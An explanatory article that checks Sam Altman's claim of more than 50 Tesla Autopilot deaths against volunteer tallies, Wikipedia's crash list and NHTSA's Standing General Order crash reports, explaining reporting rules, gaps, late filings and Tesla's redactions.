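# Sam Altman's claim of more than 50 Tesla Autopilot deaths, and what the crash record shows

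## What Altman said, and what Autopilot is

Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It holds a car's speed and keeps the car in its lane while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible for the driving. People have died in crashes involving Teslas on Autopilot, but the number of deaths and Tesla's share of the blame are disputed. On 20 January 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put the number at more than 50. He was replying to Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, on Musk's social network, X, in an argument that had started over deaths of a different kind.

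### The posts

On Monday 19 January Musk shared a report about a murder-suicide by a man who had held delusional conversations with ChatGPT. He called the case "diabolical" and wrote that the chatbot had "convinced a guy" to do it, according to NDTV (2026). He added that AI should not "pander to delusions".

Musk then shared a second post on 20 January, from an account called DogeDesigner, and added, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." DriveSpark's *Sam Altman Raises Questions Over Tesla Autopilot After Elon Musk Blames ChatGPT* names the account, and Asianet Newsable describes its owner as a crypto-focused influencer. International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Leading to Deaths* quotes the post, which said that ChatGPT "has now been linked to 9 deaths tied to its use", and that in five of them people allege the conversations led to suicide, among teenagers as well as adults.

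DogeDesigner had written "linked" and "alleged", but reporters retelling the post tended to drop that caution. NDTV reported that the post alleged the chatbot "had caused nine deaths", and Shaikh (2026), in *Sam Altman Slams Elon Musk, Tesla Over Autopilot Crash Deaths*, wrote that it claimed the model was "responsible". Both wordings are much stronger than DogeDesigner's, which claimed only that someone, such as a relative, a lawyer or a journalist, had connected the deaths to the chatbot.

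Altman replied at length a few hours later. Complex's *ChatGPT Murder-Suicide* has the fullest text. He began by complaining that Musk was inconsistent, sometimes objecting that ChatGPT is "too restrictive" and then, in cases like this one, that it is "too relaxed". In October 2025, The Daily Dot reported, Altman had himself written that OpenAI made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people who had no such problems. He was announcing that the company would loosen the restrictions, including by allowing erotica for verified adults.

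Altman then wrote that "almost a billion people use" ChatGPT and that some of them "may be in very fragile mental states". He said that OpenAI felt a "huge responsibility", that the deaths were "tragic and complicated situations", and that the company had to protect vulnerable people while keeping the product useful to everyone else. He neither disputed the nine deaths nor accepted that ChatGPT had caused them.

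Then he turned to Musk's companies. "Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot," he wrote. He said he had ridden in a car using it only once, "some time ago", and his first thought was that it was "far from a safe thing for Tesla to ...". He said he wouldn't even start on "some of the Grok decisions", and ended by telling Musk, "You take 'every accusation is a confession' so far."

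### One checkable claim

Most of that reply is opinion. Only the sentence about 50 deaths can be checked against records, and its wording is looser than it first appears.

"Apparently" marks the number as second-hand, and Altman named no source. "Related to" is about as weak as DogeDesigner's "linked to". It leaves open whether Autopilot was on at the moment of impact or had gone off some seconds before, and whether the system did anything wrong. It could cover both a crash in which a drunk driver overrode the system with the accelerator and one in which the car steered itself into a barrier. "People" covers anyone killed, inside or outside the Tesla. Altman didn't specify dates or a country.

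Altman named Autopilot, a specific Tesla product. The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026) described his target as "Tesla's self-driving software", which could equally mean Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system. If anyone has died in an FSD crash, a death count that includes FSD will be higher than one that covers only Autopilot.

NDTV cited Altman's figure alongside a 2024 report that had linked Autopilot to nearly 1,000 crashes and more than two dozen deaths, many of them involving drivers who treated the system as fully autonomous. That death toll is roughly half of Altman's number. Both could be correct, because counts can differ that much if they cover different periods or apply different rules about what makes a crash "related".

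Altman's ride is a different kind of evidence, and a poor one for judging how deadly Autopilot is. He gave no date for it and no version of the software, which Tesla changes by sending updates to its cars. A passenger can notice on one trip that the car brakes late or wanders in its lane, but he can't learn much about how often people die, because nearly all car trips end safely.

"Every accusation is a confession" is a stock phrase for people who charge others with their own faults, and Altman's point was that Musk had no standing to warn anyone off a dangerous product. His remark about Grok was part of the same charge. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, another Musk company, and users had been generating images of real people, including minors, in bikinis. On 16 January, four days before the exchange, California's attorney general sent xAI a letter ordering it to stop the creation and distribution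 of non-consensual sexualised images, Complex reported. Whether the charge of hypocrisy is fair depends on whether deaths in cars are comparable to deaths after conversations with a chatbot, but that doesn't affect whether Altman's count of Autopilot deaths is right.

Neither man was neutral, because Musk was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for up to $134 billion, claiming that OpenAI had defrauded him by turning from a nonprofit into a business. The trial was set for 27 April. According to DW, the case ended in May, when a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late.

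### No answer to the number

Musk "did not appear to respond" to Altman's message, Complex wrote. The Independent and Shaikh report no reply from Tesla either. NDTV includes an undated line in which Musk defends Autopilot as a safety improvement, but it comes straight after the 2024 report and reads as background. In this coverage, nobody at Tesla confirmed the figure, corrected it or offered another.

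Tesla already had a standing defence from two years earlier. *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), Tesla's response to a Washington Post article, called it "morally indefensible" to withhold such systems from more drivers, given what it described as "incontrovertible data" that they save lives. Electrek (2026) reported that Musk made a similar argument in April, a few months after the exchange. He wrote that "Tesla self-driving saves a lot of lives", and that even if Tesla one day prevented 90% of the world's road deaths, it would "still get sued for the 10% who did die". Electrek objected that Tesla had never released data that could support a claim of that size.

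This defence doesn't contradict Altman. Fifty people could have died in crashes related to Autopilot while the system prevented more deaths than that among everyone else who used it. Finding out would require comparing death rates, which depend on the miles driven with the system on as well as the number of deaths. Altman gave a number of users for ChatGPT but no equivalent figure for Autopilot.

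### What the system does

Autopilot has two main features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds the speed the driver has set and keeps an adjustable distance behind any vehicle in front. Autosteer, as TechSpot explains, detects the lane markings and makes small steering corrections to keep the car centred, including through curves. With both on, a Tesla can travel a long way on a highway without the driver pressing a pedal or steering.

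Autopilot can't drive to an address. Stopping at signs and getting through intersections and roundabouts require FSD, which Tesla now sells as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". *About Self-Driving*, part of Tesla's owner's manual, says that FSD "attempts to drive to your destination" but warns that none of these features "replace you as the driver". A customer who has paid for FSD therefore has the same duty to supervise as one with plain Autopilot, even though the car does more.

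The line between the two products has also moved over the years. InsideEVs' *What Tesla Autopilot And Full-Self Driving Can And Can't Do* describes a time when Tesla's traffic-light feature was in beta and the driver had to initiate or confirm driving through an intersection. A count of deaths over a decade therefore covers many versions of the software, with different abilities, under two brand names that the press often uses interchangeably.

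On 23 January, three days after Altman's post, Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had removed Autosteer from the standard equipment of new cars. Tesla had included both Autosteer and cruise control on every vehicle for nearly seven years. New cars would still come with cruise control, but buyers who wanted the car to steer itself on a highway would have to pay for FSD. TechSpot reports that the change applies to the United States and Canada; a Tesla support page for the United Kingdom still describes Autopilot as standard.

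The press gave commercial and legal reasons for the change, although the timing could suggest a reaction to Altman. Electrek attributed the change to weak demand and pressure on profits. Ro (2026), in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, thought the likely reason was a threat by California's Department of Motor Vehicles to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days over misleading advertising. The department argued that the name "Autopilot" misleads buyers because the feature is only cruise control plus lane-centring.

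### What the driver has to do

The SAE J3016 standard defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 0 and 1, a car may warn the driver, brake in an emergency, or help with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles steering and speed at the same time, but the driver must supervise constantly and be ready to take over at any moment. From Level 3 up, the system does the driving, though only under limited conditions at Levels 3 and 4.

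Autopilot and FSD in customers' cars are both Level 2 systems. The levels classify systems by who is responsible for watching the road, so even a system that can find its own way across a city stays at Level 2 as long as its maker requires a human to watch it. InsideEVs contrasts Tesla with Mercedes-Benz, whose DrivePilot had reached Level 3.

Tesla writes in *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* that both systems are for "a fully attentive driver, who has their hands on the wheel" and can take over at any moment, and that they "do not make the vehicle autonomous". General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but Tesla's system was hands-on at the time InsideEVs was writing.

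InsideEVs describes torque sensors that check whether the driver follows the instruction by registering the small turning force that a hand puts on the steering wheel. These sensors can't establish whether the driver is watching the road, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone.

That gap matters because drivers using partial automation can disengage from driving for an extended period, as the National Transportation Safety Board found in its crash investigations, which makes effective monitoring "essential". In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the board says a good monitor should add up short glances away from the road over time, since a driver can be badly distracted without looking away for long. It should also distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in the same line of sight, and warn the driver promptly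 through more than one sense. A torque sensor does neither of the first two of these, whatever alarms Tesla attaches to it.

### The two federal bodies

Two US agencies with similar initials deal with these crashes, and only one of them can make a carmaker do anything.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes to determine their causes, and can afterward recommend changes to anyone, including regulators, states and companies. According to the NTSB, the first fatal crash with driving automation engaged happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016. After investigating it, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and to better detect whether drivers are paying attention, but the carmakers had no legal duty to comply.

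The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the regulator. It can investigate whether a type of vehicle has a safety defect and order a recall if it finds one. Its investigations therefore concern all vehicles of that type, while the NTSB usually starts from a single crash.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA examine whether Autopilot poses "an unreasonable risk to safety", considering the system's operating limits, how foreseeable it is that drivers will misuse it, and their ability to turn it on outside the conditions it was built for. If NHTSA found defects, the NTSB wrote, it should use its enforcement authority, which the NTSB lacks, to make Tesla correct them. In April 2026 the NTSB still listed that recommendation as open and rated NHTSA's response acceptable. It rated the response to three others, on safety reports from companies testing driverless cars, "unacceptable",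 which is about as far as the NTSB can go when a regulator declines to act.

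## Where the figure of more than 50 deaths comes from

The closest match for Altman's unsourced number is in Wikipedia's volunteer-edited *List of Tesla Autopilot crashes*. Its October 2025 tally is 65 reported deaths, of which "NHTSA investigations or expert testimony later verified" 54. The same sentence mentions two deaths during the use of FSD, but it is unclear whether they are among the 65. A printout of the page dated 11 February 2026, on the Oregon legislature's website, still has the October tally, so Altman would almost certainly have found the same numbers if he looked at the list on 20 January.

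If Altman used this list, he probably used the verified count of 54, since most people would round the reported count of 65 to "more than 60". But a year earlier the list had 51 reported deaths and 44 verified ones, so he could also have got "more than 50" from an old copy or an article that quoted one. The claim would then rest on weaker evidence, because the 51 included unverified deaths.

All of this is an inference from the numbers. Altman could also have got the figure from a news story, a colleague or a chatbot.

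NDTV reported Altman's figure alongside an official one of over two dozen deaths, which probably came from NHTSA. *NHTSA Increases Official Report to 29 (out of 44) Deaths From Tesla*, a post on flyingpenguin, a blog hostile to Tesla, gives the agency's 2024 total as 29. But NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, the closing summary of its Autopilot investigation, has a table with only 14 deaths, in 13 fatal crashes. In 2024 a careful person could have quoted 14, 29, 44 or 51, depending on which crashes they counted.

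### A spreadsheet of fatal Tesla crashes

The larger numbers probably come from a public spreadsheet, TeslaDeaths. In 2024 flyingpenguin quoted the spreadsheet's count of Autopilot deaths as 44, which was also Wikipedia's verified total that October. The *Tesla Deaths* (2024) edition lists its author as TSLAQ, a loose online community of Tesla critics and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). Its members have a motive to find deaths, but most rows in the spreadsheet link to a news story that anyone can check.

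The spreadsheet covers much more than Autopilot crashes. *Tesla Deaths* (2022) describes it as including any accident involving a Tesla in which a driver, passenger, cyclist, motorcyclist or pedestrian died. Each crash has its own row, regardless of where it happened or what caused it. In a copy of *Tesla Deaths* stored on 24 November 2025, the case numbers go up to 553, and most of the rows for 2025 have no known connection with driver assistance. One is for four teenagers who died when a Tesla went into a river in Portugal, and another is for a Tesla driver in California whose car was hit by a police car.

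Three columns deal with Autopilot:

- "Autopilot claimed" marks crashes in which someone has said the system was on.
- "Reported in NHTSA SGO" holds the number of the report Tesla filed under the Standing General Order, NHTSA's rule that companies must report certain crashes.
- "Verified Tesla Autopilot Deaths" counts the deaths that the volunteers accept, and has a space beside it for the evidence.

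The evidence that Autopilot was involved in a death can be thin. After a driver died in Handan, China, in January 2016, his father said he believed the car had been on Autopilot. Tesla replied that it had no way of knowing, because the crash had damaged the car too badly to send its data. According to Wikipedia, Chinese media later reported that Tesla had admitted Autopilot was on two minutes before the crash. That leaves open whether it was still on at impact.

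In a more recent case, in June 2026, a Tesla crossed a lawn in Katy, Texas, at high speed, drove into a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that he was using Tesla's system, but Fortune (2026) reported that it wasn't clear "what role, if any, it played". Tesla then released data and said that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, according to Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*. The driver's statement was enough to make this a claimed Autopilot death, and Tesla's account doesn't refute the claim, because he could have overridden the system only if it was on.

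The spreadsheet's total is higher than the government's mainly because it covers more years and more countries. flyingpenguin's *NHTSA ADAS SGO and TeslaDeaths.com Compared* (2023) compares the two counts when the volunteers had 41 Autopilot deaths and the federal file had 30. The other 11 deaths all date from between January 2016 and May 2020, so the gap in this comparison didn't come from the volunteers accepting weaker evidence for recent cases. Three happened in China, Japan and Norway, where the US order doesn't apply, and eight happened in the United States before the order existed. The post blames political corruption for the gap, but it also acknowledges the more ordinary explanation that the order began in 2021 and covers only American crashes.

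### What the volunteers mean by "verified"

Wikipedia's phrase about NHTSA investigations and expert testimony suggests that someone investigated each of the 54 deaths. That is fair for some of the older ones, since NHTSA's own table of fatal Autopilot crashes includes several from 2019, before the reporting order.

The spreadsheet's 11 recent rows that count as verified, from December 2024 to August 2025, all have a federal report number. Wikipedia's verified total rose by ten over roughly the same period, so if its editors rely on the spreadsheet, nearly all of that increase comes from reports Tesla itself filed. NHTSA (2022) requires carmakers to report a fatal crash if the system was in use "at any time within 30 seconds of the crash". Such a report is good evidence that the system was on, since Tesla has no obvious reason to invent it, but it is not evidence of why the crash happened.

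Two of the rows show this. In case 471.1, a Tesla left the road in Ohio in December 2024 and its driver died. The volunteers added "probable OUI" (operating under the influence) and counted the death as verified. They also counted the death in case 497.1, in which a motorcyclist in California hit a Tesla that had already crashed.

Wikipedia lists similar cases. In Turlock, California, in 2023, a driver going the wrong way on a highway hit a Tesla head-on and died, and alcohol appears to have played a part. In Riverside, California, in 2022, a motorcyclist hit the dividing wall and fell off, and a Tesla on Autopilot then ran into the fallen motorcycle. The California Highway Patrol found that the Tesla hadn't hit the rider, but the federal file records one death for that crash. Two weeks later, in Draper, Utah, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the back of a motorcycle and killed its rider,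 and the Tesla's driver told police he hadn't seen it. There is much more reason to suspect Autopilot in the Draper crash than in the other two, but a tally counts all three deaths equally.

All of these deaths are "linked" to a product in the same loose sense as DogeDesigner's nine, meaning that someone has connected them with it, whether or not anyone has shown that it caused them. It makes sense to start a safety investigation with linked deaths, because a regulator that waited for proof of cause before recording a crash would miss most of the crashes it needed to examine. But a count of linked deaths is not a substitute for the findings of those investigations.

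One row doesn't even show that the system was on. In case 480, a Tesla hit a telephone pole in California in January 2025 and caught fire. The volunteers' note says the federal data listed "Unknown" for whether the automated system was engaged. They still counted the death as verified, apparently because a federal report existed.

### Mistakes in the rows

The 2025 rows contain several other problems, and they don't all affect the total in the same way.

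Four of the verified rows, three for July and one for August, list the location only as "USA" and include no victim or news story. Each has a federal report number and the remark "Unclear due to limits of SGO post-April 2025". The volunteers evidently couldn't tell from the federal file which crashes these were. Two of the four share a case number, 523.1.

These rows probably represent real deaths, so it would be wrong to delete them, but the same crash may also be listed elsewhere in the spreadsheet under its own name. On 6 July 2025 a Tesla ran a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man in another car. The volunteers entered this crash as case 524 (dated a day late) and left the Autopilot columns blank because no news report had mentioned driver assistance. Electrek later matched it to a federal report in which Tesla had marked the system "Verified Engaged".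 Electrek said it didn't know whether the system had caused the crash, or whether it was Autopilot or FSD.

The verified total leaves out case 524 because its columns are blank. That makes the total one too low, unless one of the three anonymous July rows is the same crash, which may well be so. In that case the total already includes the man's death, and marking case 524 as verified without deleting the anonymous row would count it twice.

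A crash in Moraine, Ohio, later the same month raises the same doubt. A Tesla Model X killed a motorcyclist, but every outlet called the car "a sedan", according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Volunteers who search the news for fatal Tesla crashes could not have found the crash, and the spreadsheet has no Ohio row for that month. Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla’s own data confirms* (2026) identified the car from Tesla's federal report. This crash could also be one of the anonymous rows.

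A Florida crash is a clearer omission. On 6 October 2025 a truck hit a Tesla that was stopped in a lane of Interstate 4, killing the Tesla's driver. The spreadsheet lists the crash as case 552, "Semi hits parked Tesla", but its Autopilot columns are blank, and there is no anonymous row for October that might cover it. Electrek later matched this crash as well to a report that the system was on. The car may have braked for no reason, or the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car in place, and Electrek couldn't tell which. It is a linked death in either case, but the November copy doesn't count it as one.

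More omissions of this kind are likely in any tally based on the reports, because the reports arrive late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier. By 15 October 2026, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes to federal reports by comparing details such as the town, month and time of day. The press had covered all nine without mentioning driver assistance.

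Other mistakes don't affect the total. Case 500.1, from April 2025, has "VA" in the state column, but the article it links to is about a crash on Interstate 35 in Daviess County, Missouri. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* describes the same crash and matches it to a federal report, so the death belongs in the tally, though the wrong label would throw off a count by state for both Virginia and Missouri. Case 480.1, a California crash from February 2025, links to a Florida television station's page that an archive saved in August 2022, two and a half years before the crash. That link must be a leftover from another row, and the volunteers wrote in their own note that they know of no news coverage.

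Volunteers fill in the spreadsheet by hand from incomplete records, so errors like these are to be expected. The errors don't suggest that anyone padded the total. The volunteers left the New Jersey and Florida crashes unmarked when they had no evidence of driver assistance, which people trying to inflate the figure would probably not have done.

### How accurate the sentence was

"More than 50" is accurate as a count of linked deaths, but only narrowly. If Altman had the 54 in mind, removing four deaths that didn't belong there would bring the count down to 50 and make his statement false. Case 480 is one candidate for removal. But the count also omitted the Florida crash, which belongs in it, and late reports would probably add others from before January 2026. The wider figure of 65 would stay above 50 after many more corrections, but it includes deaths where the link is only claimed.

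A total labelled "Autopilot" probably includes some deaths in cars that were running FSD. Tesla redacts the software version in nearly all its federal reports, so a reader usually can't tell which of the two was in use. Electrek thinks the car in New Jersey was most likely running FSD, because of the stop sign. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can work out how many of the deaths involved FSD.

"Related to" is accurate because it is such a weak claim. It covers both the rider in Draper and the wrong-way driver in Turlock. Journalists use "linked to" in the same way, as Fortune (2022) did in a headline about 11 deaths in crashes of cars with automated technology, ten of them involving Teslas. Reading either phrase as "caused by" goes beyond the evidence, though Altman's next sentence, about his own uneasy ride, encouraged that reading.

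## What carmakers must report to the US government

The volunteers rely on reports that Tesla filed under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in June 2021, for most of the recent deaths they call verified. According to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), before the order the agency heard about crashes involving driver assistance mainly from the news, owners' complaints and companies that chose to contact it, and the information varied a lot between carmakers. NHTSA set up the order to find possible defects, and the reports are hard to use for counting deaths or comparing carmakers.

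### Which crashes a company must report

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it. In May 2026 there were 106, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency expected about 43 of them to report crashes of Level 2 cars each year. Drivers, independent dealers and government bodies don't have to report anything.

A company must report a Level 2 crash on a public road in the United States if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash was over, and if at least one of these things happened:

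- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user"

A car at 70 mph covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds. NHTSA defended this reporting window in 2026 on the grounds that drivers need time to take over from the system and can be confused about whether it is on. With a much shorter window, a company could leave out a crash in which the system steered toward a hazard and the driver grabbed the wheel too late. But the 30-second window also brings in crashes in which the driver had been in sole control for 20 seconds or more. Tesla uses a window of only five seconds in its own safety statistics, which two US senators criticised in a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

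The company must report the crash within five days of having "notice" of it, which can be a signal from the car, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. It doesn't have to believe that the crash happened as alleged. NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and in 2026 it rejected suggestions that someone should verify them first.

The definition of a crash is broad too. It covers another vehicle's collision if someone alleges that a Tesla's steering or braking contributed to it, even if the Tesla touched nothing. For example, a crash could be reportable if a Tesla braked for no reason and the car behind swerved into a barrier.

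Early reports are often incomplete. A company that later receives important new information must file an update by the 15th of the following month, but it has no duty to look for that information. For example, a car may send a signal that its airbags have fired, and the driver may die in hospital a week later. If nobody tells the company about the death, its report can continue to list the injuries as unknown.

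That gap was large in the first data NHTSA published. By 15 May 2022 the agency had reports of 392 Level 2 crashes, but only 98 of the reports stated how badly anyone was hurt. Six of those 98 crashes were fatal. NHTSA's analysis left out a seventh fatal crash because the company's report didn't state which type of automation the car had.

### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 renewal

NHTSA has amended the order three times. Under the latest version, which took effect on 16 June 2025, a crash involving a Level 2 car is no longer reportable just because a vehicle was towed. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* now applies that trigger only to more automated vehicles (Level 3 and above), though Electrek's 2026 articles still list tow-aways among the triggers.

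The amendment also reduced paperwork. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for reporting some crashes and stopped requiring updates at fixed intervals when a company had nothing new to add. When two companies know about the same crash, usually only one now has to report it.

Any fatal crash that met the old rules still meets the new ones, so the amendment shouldn't have lowered the count of fatal crashes. But the count of all crashes from before June 2025 includes tow-aways that a company wouldn't have to report today, so a rise since then understates the real increase.

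NHTSA needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to require these reports. The last approval, from March 2023, was for three years, so in 2026 NHTSA asked for three more. The request drew fourteen comments, four of them from the same man. One commenter wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 cars from the order. Others wanted the agency to collect more, including near misses and miles driven.

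NHTSA kept the order as it was. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" and wrote that it wasn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of different technologies. If a pattern of crashes looks suspicious, the agency can open an investigation and ask the company for its mileage then. This is reasonable for a warning system, but it means that the public file can't show whether Autopilot is safe. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask for mileage.

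### Tesla's crashes, fatal crashes and deaths

Journalists have quoted Tesla's numbers from this file for years, but they haven't all counted the same thing. Most crashes in the file have no recorded death, and a fatal crash can kill several people.

| Date of the count | Tesla crashes | Fatal Tesla crashes | Deaths in Tesla crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2022 | 273 of 392 for all makers | – | – |
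| June 2023 | 736 | – | 17 |
| August 2025 | 2,308 of just over 2,600 | 40 of 43 | – |
| July 2026 | 3,763 | – | – |
| October 2026 | nearly 4,000 | – | – |

The Jordan Times' *Tesla driver-assistance involved in 273 US crashes* (2022) reported the 2022 figure from NHTSA's first release. The Washington Post published the 2023 figures. heise's *US authority investigates* gives the number of crashes for August 2025, and The Verge reported the number of fatal ones. The two 2026 totals come from Electrek.

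Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) shows a steep rise in first-half crash counts, from 180 in 2022 to 261, 269, 476 and then 826 in 2026. Electrek thought 2026 was on pace to "roughly double" the 1,043 crashes of 2025. Doubling the first-half count gives 1,652, only about 58% more than the 2025 total, but late reports could well close the gap.

The 207 crashes in the headline happened in May 2026, a record at the time. In *Tesla's record month* (2026), Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, put the July total at 236, four of them fatal. Tesla had reported 157 crashes for the whole of 2021. The public had not heard that driver assistance was involved in any of the four fatal crashes.

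More cars and more driving would produce more crashes even if the system were getting safer, as Electrek acknowledges. Its editor has tested a recent version of FSD and thinks it is "genuinely improving". He suspects drivers are paying less attention as the software gets better. That is plausible, but a count of crashes can't show whether it's true.

A current total for deaths is harder to find, partly because each report gives only the worst injury in the crash, not the number of deaths. Three people died in one of the July crashes, in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, and two in another, in Ashby, Minnesota, according to 凤凰网's *4起致命事故、至少7人丧生！特斯拉辅助驾驶单月236起事故创纪录* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lambert's article. The four fatal crashes therefore killed at least seven people, but counting the fatal reports would give four.

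So the number of fatal crashes is a minimum for the number of deaths, and counting the deaths requires police statements and news reports. The most recent tally, also by volunteers, is on the website Tesla Death, which in late October 2026 listed 104 Autopilot deaths and six FSD deaths. Its volunteers, like those behind the older spreadsheet, had trouble telling the two systems apart. The August 2025 count of 40 fatal crashes doesn't contradict Altman's "more than 50" deaths, because it counts each crash once however many people died, and it leaves out the foreign and older crashes that the volunteers include.

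### Crashes that never reach the file

Tesla has better data than most carmakers because its cars send telemetry to the company over the mobile network, but it still doesn't learn of every crash. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), released as the agency ended its Autopilot investigation, a car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. Even then, Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off an explosive safety device, such as an airbag or a seat-belt tightener.

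Nationally, airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that police recorded in 2021. That figure covers every make of car and includes minor crashes that nobody would have to report under the order, so it isn't an estimate of the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla knows about. It does suggest that a carmaker relying on airbag signals alone would miss most crashes. NHTSA itself found crashes in which Autopilot was on and Tesla had received no signal.

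Airbags probably fire in most crashes that kill someone inside a Tesla, so for those deaths, whether the car can still send data matters more than whether its airbags fired. In their letter, the senators point out that Tesla receives nothing when a crash destroys the car's communication system, which has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. The death in Handan, China, is an older example.

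A fatal crash usually makes the local news, and a news story counts as notice to Tesla. But Tesla has to report the crash only if the system was on, and local reporters rarely know whether it was. If the driver died and the car sent no data, there may be nobody left to allege that Autopilot was involved, so some of the worst crashes are among the easiest to miss. Investigators can still recover the car's data recorder from the wreck if they think to look for it.

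Telemetry is less useful for detecting crashes that hit people outside the car, because a Tesla can kill a pedestrian or a motorcyclist without its airbags going off. Some cars have a hood that lifts to soften such an impact, and NHTSA counts it among the devices that trigger a signal. Without a signal, the company may learn of the crash only if someone reports it.

### Late reports and the audit

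Other crashes are reported, but months late. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's reporting after noticing that many of its reports came several months after the crashes. The rules had required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the others a few at a time. It told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

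Tesla, for example, took seven months to report a fatal crash of 28 November 2023, filing the report on 27 June 2024. The next day, according to a document from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's camera-only system, the company began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see well. If Tesla learned of the crash only that June, the gap in its data also delayed work on a fix.

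A late report isn't necessarily a violation, because the deadline is counted from when the company learns of the crash. So in a September 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla when it first learned of each crash. The letter lists 123 reports, about 5% of the Tesla crashes in the file at the time. NHTSA also asked about crashes that customers had told Tesla about but Tesla might never have reported, in which Autopilot or FSD was allegedly on.

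In a revised letter in October, NHTSA wrote that Tesla had recognised that some of its data sources "were not identifying incidents as intended" and had begun to search the older data for crashes it had missed. The agency asked whether Tesla had finished that search, and how it handles a complaint or lawsuit that its telemetry doesn't support. The second question matters because the order requires a report when someone makes an allegation, and a company that waited for its own data to confirm the allegation would be applying a stricter test.

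In its October letter, NHTSA named one crash that Tesla hadn't reported and asked the company to explain why. The crash killed four people, and The Independent had reported in September that Tesla blamed a drunk driver. Drunkenness alone wouldn't have been a good reason not to report the crash, because reporting under the order depends on whether the system was on, and a drunk driver can still turn on Autopilot.

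NHTSA's audit was still open in October 2026, according to Electrek. Whatever it finds, the counts for recent months are provisional. When Electrek added a new release of the data in July 2026, the total for May rose from 68 crashes to 207. Someone who had looked a few weeks earlier might have concluded that Tesla's numbers were falling.

### Why Tesla dominates the file

Tesla accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 crashes in the file, but that doesn't necessarily mean Autopilot is far more dangerous than other companies' systems. The 2022 figures look especially bad for Tesla. PBS's *U.S. safety regulator says automakers reported nearly 400 crashes* reports that Tesla had about 830,000 cars with driver assistance on US roads, while Honda, which came second with 90 crashes, had about six million. That works out at 329 reported crashes per million cars for Tesla and 15 for Honda, a ratio of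 about 22 to one.

Much of this gap could come from the reporting. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to tell them about a crash. A Honda driver who breaks an arm has little reason to call Honda, and may not mention the lane-keeping system if he does. Tesla receives an automatic report if the car's airbags deploy and its antenna survives the crash. A carmaker with poor data can look safe in this file because it doesn't know about its crashes.

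But NHTSA wrote in 2024 that Tesla's better telemetry did "not fully account for the difference". It declined to rely on a comparison of the counts and instead examined individual crashes, including how long a hazard had been visible and what the driver did about it.

Mileage could also explain the gap. Electrek believes that Tesla owners drive more miles with driver assistance on than any other carmaker's customers. If so, Tesla would have the most crashes even if its system were exactly as safe as the others. Nobody outside the company can check how much of the gap this accounts for, because the order doesn't require carmakers to report mileage or even the number of cars, and Tesla doesn't publish auditable mileage. The senators asked NHTSA to require both mileage and car counts, three weeks after the agency had explained why it wouldn't require mileage.

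Double counting can also inflate the totals. One crash may produce an initial report and several updates, and under the old rules a carmaker and its supplier might each have filed a report. NHTSA therefore warned in 2022 that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric". It gives reports of the same crash a shared code, but the code can be missing or wrong if a company enters the car's identification number incorrectly. Electrek kept only the latest version of each report, so its totals should be mostly free of this problem.

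Finally, many of these crashes weren't the system's fault. NHTSA reviewed 956 Tesla crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on, including some from before the order. It set aside 165 because another vehicle was to blame, and 81 because they had nothing to do with Autopilot or the system wasn't fully on. Those two groups make up about a quarter of the total.

### What Tesla blacks out

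The public might be able to sort the crashes in the same way if it could read the full reports. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three parts of each report: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was built for, and the narrative of what happened. Tesla claims it for all three on virtually every report. Electrek found that Tesla had redacted 99.9% of its narratives. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of theirs.

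NHTSA sees the full text, and its staff relied mainly on Tesla's narratives when they reviewed 510 of the 956 crashes. The agency can therefore investigate despite the redactions, but everyone else, including researchers and the families of people who died, can't check its conclusions or look into crashes it didn't pursue.

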